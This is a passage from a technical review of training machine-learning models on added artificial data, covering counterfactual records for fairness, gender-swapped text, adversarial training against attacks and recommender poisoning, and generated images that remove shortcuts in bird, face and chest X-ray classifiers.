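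Training encourages closeness but does not guarantee it, so a filter removes every generated record that breaks the thresholds. Whether a record describes a plausible person depends on the discriminator alone, because the filter does not check this. Each remaining record gets the original's label.

The simplest way to use these records is to add them to the training set, which works with any learning algorithm. Li and colleagues also use them for distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss over a range of possible distributions near the data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data itself. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) introduced SenSR, an earlier method whose range covers changes to a person's sensitive information. But SenSR creates its altered records by moving real ones through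 a continuous space, which can produce records of people who could not exist.

Li and colleagues instead choose from the counterparts they have already generated. At each training step, they train the model on the original record and the counterpart with the highest loss. Suppose a borrower who repaid has three counterparts, and the model estimates their chances of repaying at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The losses are 0.22, 0.36 and 0.69, so the model trains on the third. When the differences between records are small, this acts much like a penalty on steep changes in the loss between comparable people.

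### Results on census records

The task on Adult was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Li and colleagues compared the predictions for pairs of real people in the test set who were comparable but had different marital statuses. The table gives a neural network's mean gap within pairs, in percentage points of predicted probability. The amounts of added data are relative to the original training set.

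| Training method | AUC | Gap, both earn over $50,000 | Gap, both earn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.882 | 33.21 | 13.03 |
| Marital status deleted | 0.882 | 32.90 | 11.83 |
| SenSR | 0.860 | 28.68 | 14.88 |
| 500% random counterparts added | 0.881 | 27.94 | not reported |
| 44.5% generated counterparts added | 0.880 | 26.05 | 10.42 |
| Training on the worst counterpart | 0.879 | 17.46 | 5.48 |

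Deleting marital status hardly helped, presumably because it can still be inferred from the relationship column. Adding generated counterparts narrowed both gaps with almost no loss of AUC, and training on the worst counterpart narrowed them much further. However, the worst-counterpart method chose from a pool of generated records 226% the size of the original data, while the simpler method added only 44.5%, so its advantage may come partly from the larger number. Also, the first gap was measured on only 193 test pairs.

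The random counterparts met the same thresholds, but Li and colleagues changed their features without regard to plausibility. The realistic counterparts achieved a better result with far fewer generated records, which suggests that realism helps. Still, the random ones achieved about three quarters of the reduction that the realistic ones did at 44.5%, so much of the benefit probably comes from showing the model many nearby records with the same label.

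To test realism further, Li and colleagues trained a model on generated records alone. Its accuracy on real people, averaged equally over the two labels, was 74.0%, compared with 76.2% for a model trained on real data. A model trained on the altered records from SenSeI, a method related to SenSR, reached 67.8%.

The choice of model can matter more than the antidote data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of only 10.29 for high earners without added data, and a higher AUC (0.926). Adding counterparts reduced this gap to 8.89. But XGBoost's gap for low earners was 11.62, about twice that of the neural network with worst-counterpart training.

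Results on other datasets were mixed. On law school records, adding counterparts cut the neural network's gap for people who passed the bar exam from 5.38 to 1.59 and slightly raised the AUC, but deleting race without adding counterparts cut the gap to 1.97. On Dutch census records, where the sensitive attribute was sex, adding counterparts reduced the gap for positive pairs from 15.88 to 8.71 and the AUC from 0.902 to 0.871. Deleting the sex column instead gave a smaller gap of 8.18 and a higher AUC of 0.882. Doing both reduced the gap to 6.78, with an AUC of 0.878. Deletion and a different type of model are therefore worth trying before building a generator.

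Li and colleagues used the same definition of similarity for training and testing. The test pairs are real people whom the model had not seen, so the comparison isn't circular, but it shows only that the method works for that definition. Clara, with 12 papers, and Vincent, with 18, would probably be too far apart to count as comparable, so a model could score well on this test and still fail to account for the disadvantage that Álvarez and Ruggieri describe.

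### Is it right to copy the label?

Suppose a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions. Among applicants with the same finances, the officers approved 640 of 800 people in group A (80%) and 100 of 200 in group B (50%). For each applicant, the bank adds a synthetic counterpart with the same finances and decision but from the other group. Each group then has 1,000 records with 740 approvals, so the model learns an approval rate of 74% for both. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that counterfactual examples can improve both individual and group fairness, and here they close the gap between the groups for people with these finances.

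But 74% is an average of the two old rates, weighted by group size. If the officers discriminated against group B and the rate for group A was correct, both groups should get 80%. Copying would give group B most of the increase it should get, but would wrongly lower the rate for group A. If the groups were the same size, both rates would become 65%, and group B would get only half the increase it should.

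If the labels record real outcomes, the groups may differ for reasons that the other features do not capture, and a label copied to a counterpart is then often wrong. The clearest examples are in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests language models on emergency patients by changing the patients' gender. It leaves out pregnancy and complaints such as prostate and ovarian problems, because changing the gender would make those patients implausible. Copying is easiest to defend when the labels are accurate and the other features explain them equally well in both groups. But in that case a model with enough real records could learn equal treatment from them, so the counterparts would mainly help where data are scarce.

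A related weakness is that the definition of comparable people requires them to have equal labels. An applicant from group B whom an officer wrongly refused is comparable only with other refused applicants. The pair that best reveals discrimination, a refused applicant and an approved one with the same finances, appears neither in the generator's training pairs nor in the test. A model could therefore reproduce every biased decision and still have no gap within the comparable pairs.

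A developer who distrusts the labels could estimate what the counterpart's label would have been, as the minority collectives of Ben-Dov and colleagues did for their own members. The developer could also check how much the model's predictions depend on the suspect labels. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) assumes that up to a set number of training labels may be biased, changes some of them, retrains the model, and checks whether the prediction for a particular person changes. If it does, that person's result depends on labels that may be wrong, though the method does not show which labels are correct.

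### Swapping gendered words in text

For text, the usual method is counterfactual data augmentation, in which the developer adds a copy of every sentence that has gendered words, with those words swapped. "The engineer said he would review the code" becomes "The engineer said she would review the code". When the model is a classifier, the copy keeps the original's label. A language model learns to predict words from the words around them, so the rest of the sentence serves the same purpose as the copied label.

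According to *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026), the method first proved effective in 2018, for working out whom a pronoun refers to. Other researchers soon extended it to more tasks and to languages in which swapping a word also changes the grammar of other words. A 2019 variant randomly swapped words in the original sentences instead of adding swapped copies. By 2022, researchers were using human-written rewrites to train neural networks to make the changes.

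Swapping still works well in simple classification. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a small classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between texts about men and texts about women. Swapping reduced the gap to 0.7 points, with a slight loss of overall accuracy, while examples written by a language model reduced it to 1.9 points.

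Swapping terms correctly is harder in real text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had a person check 100 results for each attribute. Plain swaps were correct 40% of the time for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. When a language model checked grammar, facts and context before each swap, the figures rose to 77%, 78% and 46%. But the checks rejected most swaps for age and religion, so the imbalance between groups in the text hardly changed. Writers often use "he" or "she" in passing, but they tend to mention someone's age or religion only when it matters to the content.

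Poor swaps can also damage a language model. Parihar and colleagues tested how often BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. Training on plain swaps lowered this from 79.9% to 68.4%. The score was 78.7% when a larger model first rewrote the swapped sentences with more context and the researchers removed the 30% on which BERT was most uncertain. Both methods reduced bias only slightly. BERT scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites 60.0% of the time before this training, 58.6% after training on plain swaps and 57.8% after training on the rewritten ones. A neutral model would score 50%.

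These comparisons do not separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of the extra training. Görge and colleagues did so by also training models on similar text without swaps. Across three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, much of the apparent benefit shrank or disappeared. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64.1% of pairs at the start, 62.5% after training on the checked swaps and 60.3% after training on unaltered text. Its score on a test of common sense fell from 60.0% to 54.6% with the swaps, but the swaps did not cause the drop, since training on unaltered text lowered the score to 53.6%.

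The swaps did clearly change how the model completed sentences about jobs. For ten stereotypically male jobs, about 79% of the gendered words in Llama 3.1 8B's completions were male at the start, compared with 80% after training on unaltered text and 53% after training on the checked swaps. For ten stereotypically female jobs, the share of female words was 71% at the start, 60% after training on unaltered text and 74% after training on the swaps. Görge and colleagues had added swapped sentences only for the under-represented group, women, which made female words more likely everywhere. Swapping sentences in both directions might have avoided this.

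Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested swaps during a language model's original training instead of afterwards. They took two versions of the open model OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found professions for which each showed gender bias. They then changed the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions and repeated a few hundred early training steps. Both models showed less bias than when the same steps were repeated on the original documents. This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training data contribute to gender bias, but the repeated stretch was too short to tell whether the effect would last through full training. Because the researchers altered existing documents, their data are not antidote data in the strict sense.

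Gender swaps are also a common way to test a finished model, and these tests need a control too. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping a patient's gender changed a language model's answers 15% of the time in one case, but notes that harmless rewordings can also change answers. When the paper repeated an earlier study of racial bias in pain treatment, it found five significant differences between demographic groups, and harmless rewordings produced the same kind of difference for four of them. A developer who counted every changed answer as bias could add antidote data to correct what is mostly sensitivity to wording.

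## Robustness to small input changes and to corrupted training data

Adversarial training is the main defence against adversarial examples. Like antidote data, it uses artificial examples, but it generates new ones throughout training instead of adding a fixed set beforehand.

### Adversarial training

At each step, the training algorithm takes some real examples, alters each one to raise the current model's loss as much as possible, and trains on the altered versions with their original labels. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

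Σ max ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The maximum covers every alteration δ that changes no feature by more than a set amount ε, the perturbation size.

In the bank example, the model scores applicants as 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt − 0.14, so a past borrower with income 0.50 and debt 0.60 scores −0.10. If she defaulted and ε is 0.1, the worst alteration raises her income to 0.60 and lowers her debt to 0.50, which lifts her score to 0.04, enough for approval. The algorithm trains on this altered record, still labelled as a default, and adjusts the weights to lower the score of such records. Because the weights have changed slightly, it recalculates all the alterations at the next step.

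For a linear model, a single calculation finds the worst alteration. For a neural network, the algorithm approximates it with several steps of projected gradient descent, as in the recommender method, but in the direction that increases the loss. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten such steps for each small photograph. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

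### Why a fixed set of adversarial examples can fail

Making the adversarial examples once and adding them to the dataset as antidote data would take much less computation. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this on the Adult census task of predicting who earns over $50,000. They trained an ordinary model, froze it, and used it to make ten adversarially altered copies of the training data. They then trained new models on the original records and the copies.

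The attacks could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours. Perturbation size is measured in standard deviations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, as a percentage. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Logistic regression, no attack | Logistic regression, attack of 0.3 | Neural network, no attack | Neural network, attack of 0.3 |
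|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 76.45 | 64.12 | 78.27 | 62.75 |
| Fixed adversarial examples added | 69.56 | 29.58 | 78.61 | 4.45 |
| New adversarial examples at every step | 74.02 | 71.88 | 77.53 | 74.20 |

The neural network trained on the fixed set performed far worse under attack than the one trained with no added data. A developer who tested only on unaltered records would have missed this, because the network trained on the fixed set had the highest accuracy on those records.

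An invented example suggests how such a collapse can happen. Suppose high earners average 0.2 on some feature and low earners average −0.2, so an ordinary model gives the feature a positive weight. An attack of size 0.3 on that model lowers the high earners' average to −0.1 and raises the low earners' average to 0.1. A model trained mostly on these altered copies learns the reverse pattern, that low values indicate high income. The next attack pushes the other way, and raising the high earners' average from 0.2 to 0.5 makes them look like low earners to this model. With continual generation, the weight settles near zero, because the next attack could exploit any other weight.

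The experiment covers only one dataset and one way of making a fixed set, and copies made against several different models might have done better. Rivas and Frank also report only averages for the fixed set, though a difference of more than 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

This result matters for using antidote data against adversarial examples, because antidote data are usually fixed. Points calculated against one model correct that model's weaknesses, but training on them produces a new model with different weaknesses, which an attacker can study. The full method of Rastegarpanah and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it retrains the recommender after every adjustment to the invented ratings. A developer could do the same for robustness, but the target measure F would have to be the loss under new attacks on each retrained model. Fairness methods have less of this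 problem, since most people in a disadvantaged group do not alter their records in response to the model.

Fixed artificial data can still help if the developer adds it to the dataset as new, unaltered examples and lets adversarial training perturb them again at every step.

### Why robust models need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an ordinary one. In one theoretical case, a single example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

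A calculation shows why. Suppose a model takes a weighted sum of one informative feature, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 1,000 irrelevant features with random values of typical size 1. The informative feature has a weight of 1. The irrelevant ones should have weights of zero, but when the model is trained on a small dataset, they get weights of 0.01 or −0.01 by chance.

On ordinary inputs, the contributions of the irrelevant features mostly cancel out. Their total is typically about 0.3, which rarely outweighs a score of 1. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can choose the changes so that their effects add up, shifting the score by 0.1 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.1, enough to reverse the typical prediction. With 100 times as much data, the chance weights would be about a tenth as large, and the same attack would shift the score by only 0.2.

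Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that the extra examples need no human labels. They used an ordinary classifier to label half a million additional photographs, then used these in adversarial training. Researchers later began generating the extra photographs. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, say that Gowal and colleagues brought diffusion models into adversarial training in 2021, and that Wang and colleagues made a further advance in 2023 by using better diffusion models.

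### How much generated images help

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks. The standard attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training while keeping the network and the length of training the same. They drew the generated images from a set of 50 million.

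| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The gain of 17 points probably overstates the usual benefit. The network was a vision transformer, a type that easily overfits small datasets, and the researchers did not stop training when overfitting began. In results listed by Huang and colleagues, more traditional networks scored 55.3% without generated images, 63.4% with one million and 67.3% with 20 million. These networks also differed in size and training time, but doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the images.

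This success is surprising because generators that learned only from the training records did no better than class weights in the earlier evidence on tabular data, and the diffusion models of Wang and colleagues had no additional real data either. But adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall as training continues, even though the training loss keeps improving. Reweighting cannot solve this problem because the network can still memorise a photograph that is given more weight, whereas a generated photograph is a new input. Adversarial training of image classifiers is therefore one of the clearest cases in which artificial examples achieve something that reweighting cannot.

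Researchers disagree about how much the quality of generated images matters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models on images from seven versions of their generators and found that better images gave better results. With the poorest images, it was best to use additional computing mostly for a larger network, while with good ones it was best to enlarge the network and the dataset at similar rates. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality is not the most important factor. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on generated images needed fewer internal features to separate the classes.

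### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% in July 2026. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, it was 62.12%, but the attacks could change each colour value by at most 4, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024.

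Both records use *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds no data. It modifies a trained network so that small variations in its internal features around their average have no effect. But the CIFAR-10 record holder has the same architecture as the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 73.71% with several hundred million generated images. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a larger network and longer training than in their comparison above.

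Generated images have made less difference on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues added four million of them, which raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. But the second network's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.8% under a different kind of attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that the CIFAR-10 score will plateau near 90%, even with unlimited perfect generated images. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would also be about 90%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, for reasons such as the attack having made a picture look like a different animal. Without these images,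 the model's score rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. A company whose users have little reason to attack its model may decide that robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

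### Adding users to resist poisoning

The adversarial training described so far protects a trained model against altered inputs. Recommenders also face data poisoning, often by fake users who promote certain products. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) divides the defences into those that remove the bad data and those that make training less sensitive to it.

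In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial poisoning training, a defence against attackers who inject fake users to distort a recommender's output. The developer also injects artificial users, but chooses their ratings to reduce the recommender's overall training loss. These ratings reinforce the patterns that already fit most of the data, which reduces the influence of the attacker's users.

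Suppose 20 genuine viewers give a film an average of 2 stars, and an attacker adds five users who give it 5. The average rises from 2 to 2.6. If the developer adds 25 artificial users who give it 2 stars, the average falls to 2.3, which halves the attack's effect. But the developer doesn't know that the genuine average is 2. If it set the artificial ratings to the film's contaminated average of 2.6, the average would not change.

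The defence can therefore work only if the artificial users resemble genuine users more than they resemble fake ones. A recommender can achieve this by using patterns across many films, as long as genuine users are the large majority and the fake ones rate differently. *PORE* (2023) points out that methods that detect and remove fake users depend on a similar assumption. An attacker who closely imitates ordinary tastes would weaken both defences.

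Most other adversarial training for recommenders perturbs the model's parameters instead of adding users. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) argues that this may not resist poisoning well and can make recommendations less accurate. It adds that recommenders are easy to mislead because most users rate very few items. That is a reason to add data, though the paper's own defence combines data processing with changes to the model. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) objects that applying equally strong perturbations to every user, as if each faced the worst attack, may worsen recommendations for users whom no attack affects.

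These defences rely on experiments with known attacks, and a new attack might defeat them. *PORE* instead proves that a certain number of a user's recommendations will stay the same whatever ratings a limited number of fake users submit.

Artificial users who reinforce common patterns could also harm genuine users with unusual tastes, whose ratings would make up a smaller share of the data. Developers using this defence should check the errors for such users separately.

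### Robustness and fairness together

Research on images usually measures fairness between classes of objects instead of groups of people. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes after adversarial training. According to *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (2024), such differences are less prominent after ordinary training. The paper reduces the differences between classes by training on blends of two examples, and proves that this works for linear models when the data in each class follow a normal distribution.

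A single set of generated images can improve both fairness and robustness to some extent. *FERD* (2025) trains a small robust model to imitate a larger one, using only generated images. Using equal numbers of images from every class still left some classes much less robust than others, so the method generates more images for the weak classes. Ma and colleagues similarly found that making all cells the same size was not the best way to narrow a gap on tabular data. Improving some classes may make others worse. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) made training focus more on vulnerable classes, which greatly improved robust accuracy for cats and deer but slightly reduced it for some of the strongest classes.

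Rivas and Frank report the most detailed results for groups of people. They compared the shares of men and women whom a model predicted to be high earners. With ordinary logistic regression, the gap was 19.0 percentage points on unaltered records and 23.9 under attack. With adversarial training, it was 18.5 and 19.2. Adversarial training thus largely kept attacks from widening the gap but hardly changed the gap on unaltered records.

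Adversarial training did hurt women on unaltered records. The share of high-earning women whom the model correctly classified fell from 49% to 40%, while the share for men fell from 62% to 58%. The equal opportunity gap therefore grew from 12 to 17 points. This may not be a general effect, because the gap varied by almost five points between runs and barely changed for the neural network.

Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The table shows results for logistic regression under an attack of 0.3. All figures are percentages or percentage points. A negative gap in true positive rates means the rate is higher for women.

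| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Gap in high-income predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial | 71.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial, moderate limit | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Adversarial, tightest limit | 59.0 | 0.3 | −19.9 |

The moderate limit halved the gap in predictions and kept part of the gain in robustness. The tightest limit almost closed that gap, but balanced accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, and the model missed far more high earners among men than among women. Under the tightest limit, the neural network's accuracy stayed above that of ordinary training (67.0% compared with 62.8%), but its true positive rates for men and women also ended up 22.5 points apart.

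This reversal follows from the choice of fairness measure. Let π be the share of a group that earns over $50,000, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, with m for men and w for women. The gap in high-income predictions is then

πₘ(TPRₘ − TPR_w) + (1 − πₘ)(FPRₘ − FPR_w) + (πₘ − π_w)(TPR_w − FPR_w).

A larger share of men than women in these records have high incomes, so the last term is positive for any model that does better than guessing. To bring the total to zero, the model has to give men a lower true positive rate than women, a lower false positive rate, or both. On unaltered records, the moderate limit narrowed the gap largely by reducing the share of men predicted to be high earners, which fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0 point.

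Rivas and Frank changed the training objective but did not add records to balance the groups. A developer using antidote data could add records of high-earning women, which would act more directly on the rate that adversarial training had lowered. The developer could then apply new perturbations to all the records at every training step. To find out whether this improves both fairness and robustness, the developer would have to measure each group's true positive rate with and without an attack.

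## Robustness to misleading correlations and new settings

A model can also fail without an attacker if it relies on a spurious correlation, as the bank's model did with steady monthly deposits. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model predicts the label from a feature that usually accompanies it rather than from the features that define it.

Waterbirds and CelebA are two image datasets commonly used as tests. Researchers made the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, and the rarest combination has only 56 pictures. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, in which a network must recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, so the network can learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic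 Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 94.9% on CelebA. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 63.7% and 47.8%, respectively.

### How added examples remove a shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 waterbirds, 950 of them on water, and 1,000 landbirds, 950 of them on land. A model that looks only at the background gets 95% right. One that looks only at the bird's shape, which is sometimes blurred or hidden, can get 90%, so training favours the background.

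If a developer adds 900 waterbirds on land and 900 landbirds on water, both kinds of bird appear equally often on each background. The background rule is now right for 1,900 of 3,800 pictures, or 50%, while the shape rule is still right for 90%, so training favours shape. This is cell balancing with the background treated as the group.

Reweighting the rare pictures would produce the same balance, but a large network could memorise them, as in adversarial training. A related method, Group-DRO, trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Like reweighting, it adds no data, so it depends on having enough real examples of the rare combinations.

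### Why plain prompting fails

Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns a written prompt into an image, often fails to generate the missing pictures. When Basu and colleagues asked it for a photo of a waterbird on land, more than half of the pictures contained water, even when they explicitly excluded water. This is probably because the generator learned from photographs in which waterbirds are usually on water. It has the same shortcut as the classifier it is supposed to correct, so a developer who trusts the prompt will add images with mislabelled backgrounds to the data.

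The generated pictures also looked more polished than real Waterbirds pictures, which often look unnatural because the birds are pasted onto backgrounds. A classifier trained on the generated pictures therefore has to work on a different kind of picture. An earlier method used very specific prompts, such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", but the developer has to know which species and backgrounds to name.

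### Generators trained on each group

Basu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on real pictures from each group. Their most elaborate version builds on DreamBooth, a technique for training an image generator to depict a particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from a few photographs. DreamBooth links the photographs to an invented word, which the user can put in a prompt. Because people within a group such as blond men can look very different, the researchers sorted each group into clusters of similar pictures and trained a separate generator on each cluster. They used three clusters per group for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA.

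The generators produced 5,000 pictures per group. A filter then scored each picture with CLIP, a model that measures how well images match texts or other images. The score gave equal weight to how well the picture matched the name of its class and how close it was to the average of the group's real pictures. The researchers kept the 75% with the highest scores. Choosing pictures at random instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about three percentage points on each dataset.

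They first trained the classifier on only the generated pictures, with equal numbers from every group. They then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on the real pictures. The earlier layers extract features from a picture, and the last layer weights them. Retraining the whole network on the real pictures, which were biased, could have taught it the shortcut again.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the third dataset, UTKFace, the task is to recognise a person's sex from a picture of their face. The researchers selected the training pictures so that most of the females were adults and most of the males were children. In the right-hand column, only one training picture in a thousand breaks the correlation, which is about five pictures in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

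| Dataset and method | Original data | 99.9% bias |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 |
| Waterbirds, Group-DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 |
| Waterbirds, plain prompts | 74.6 | 69.9 |
| Waterbirds, clustered generators | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| CelebA, Group-DRO | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| CelebA, plain prompts | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| CelebA, clustered generators | 84.1 | 81.8 |
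| UTKFace, ordinary training | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| UTKFace, Group-DRO | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| UTKFace, plain prompts | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| UTKFace, clustered generators | 76.0 | 60.5 |

On the original data, Group-DRO did better than the clustered generators on all three datasets, and it needs no image generator. A few dozen real examples of the rare combination were enough for it to work. With 99.9% bias, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the generated images kept most of their benefit.

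The training data contained almost no blond men, so the researchers prompted the generators trained on blond women to produce men. This was possible because Stable Diffusion had already learned what blond men look like from its own, much larger collection of images. The generators in the tabular experiments lacked this kind of outside knowledge, and Group-DRO had no access to it. The large difference at 99.9% bias therefore shows the value of outside information, which a developer might also obtain by searching for real photographs of blond men.

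This went wrong on UTKFace with 99.9% bias, where plain prompts worked better. The generators had to produce pictures of girls after learning from pictures of boys, and many of the results still showed boys, were black and white, or looked unlike the rest of the dataset. The filter could check only whether a picture matched the text, because there were too few real pictures of girls for comparison.

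Basu and colleagues tried simply adding the generated pictures to the real ones and training once, and the result may be the most important one for antidote data. Worst-group accuracy was 77.9% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, and the CelebA figure was hardly better than with ordinary training. They suspect that the generated pictures differ too much from the real ones. If a network can tell the two apart, it can learn the right rule for generated pictures and keep using the shortcut for real ones. So their successful method changes how the model is trained as well as the data, which gives up one of the main attractions of antidote data.

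### Medical images from other hospitals

Hospitals use different equipment and see different patients, so a model trained at one often does worse at another. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated images help. They trained diffusion models on medical images, generated equal numbers of images for each sex or hospital while keeping diseases as common as before, and added them to the real training images.

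For slides of lymph nodes, training with both generated images and random colour changes raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% relative to training with neither. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and random colour changes alone achieved nearly all of this gain. Adding generated images raised accuracy by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. For photographs of skin, generated images raised the share of dangerous cancers that the model caught in an Australian dataset by 63.5% when the training data contained at most 100 cases from the rarer sex. But the generator had already learned from unlabelled Australian photographs, so the setting was not entirely new to it.

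The chest X-ray experiment was a stricter test, because the generator was built without any data from the second dataset. In relative terms, the average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. Testing on a second dataset matters because a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts from a model narrowed the gaps between groups in the original setting, but not reliably in new ones.

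### Three ways to edit a chest X-ray

Anyone generating a medical image has to decide what else should change along with the disease. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied this for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They assumed that age makes effusion more likely, and that both age and effusion reduce lung volume. Suppose a generator starts from the X-ray of a healthy 55-year-old and has to add an effusion. The researchers compared three ways of setting the other variables:

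- The deterministic way changes only the effusion and keeps the patient's age and lung volume as they were, although fluid should leave the lungs less room.
- The undirected way adjusts everything that is statistically associated with effusion. The lungs shrink, but the patient also tends to become older, because patients with effusions are older on average.
- The causal way changes only the consequences of the effusion. The lungs shrink and the patient's age stays the same.

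In the generated images, changing the effusion shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method, 3.8 with the causal one and 3.5 with the deterministic one.

The researchers then deliberately created a shortcut by selecting training X-rays so that most of the men were healthy and most of the women had effusions. On unbiased test data, a classifier's AUC was 91.4 (guessing scores 50) when half of each sex in the training data had effusions. It fell to 81.8 when 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had effusions. They added as many generated images as real ones, with these proportions reversed. Edited versions of real X-rays, made in the causal way, raised the AUC to 84.3, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

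When all the men in the training X-rays were healthy and all the women were ill, the classifier's AUC was 50.3, and the same method raised it only to 52.7. The generator had learned from the same X-rays, which included no men with an effusion, so it could not separate signs of disease from signs of sex. Stable Diffusion could generate images of blond men, even though the dataset had very few, only because it had learned about them from other data.

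The choice of method mattered more when few of the images had labels. The average AUC across all bias levels and amounts of labelling was 78.9 without added images. Entirely new images raised it to 80.7 with the deterministic method, 82.2 with the undirected one and 82.3 with the causal one. Edited versions of real X-rays did slightly worse on average than entirely new images, because with few labelled images there was little variety to start from.

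Ibrahim and colleagues also trained classifiers on biased data with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC, a dataset from a different source. They had balanced the generated images by sex but had not controlled for age. The age gap in the table is the difference in AUC, in points, between the age groups for which the classifier did best and worst.

| Added images | AUC, new images | Age gap, new images | AUC, edited X-rays | Age gap, edited X-rays |
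|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 8.7 | 87.3 | 8.7 |
| Deterministic | 89.2 | 5.5 | 89.1 | 6.2 |
| Undirected | 89.0 | 7.0 | 89.4 | 7.7 |
| Causal | 89.2 | 5.2 | 89.7 | 6.7 |

All the methods narrowed the age gap, but the undirected one helped least. It tended to make the patients it generated old if they had an effusion and young if they were healthy. The added data therefore strengthened the link between age and disease while weakening the link between sex and disease. The sex gap, which the researchers were trying to reduce, fell by a similar small amount with every method (from 2.1 points to about 1.9 or 2.0), so a developer who checked only the sex gap would have missed how the methods differed on age.

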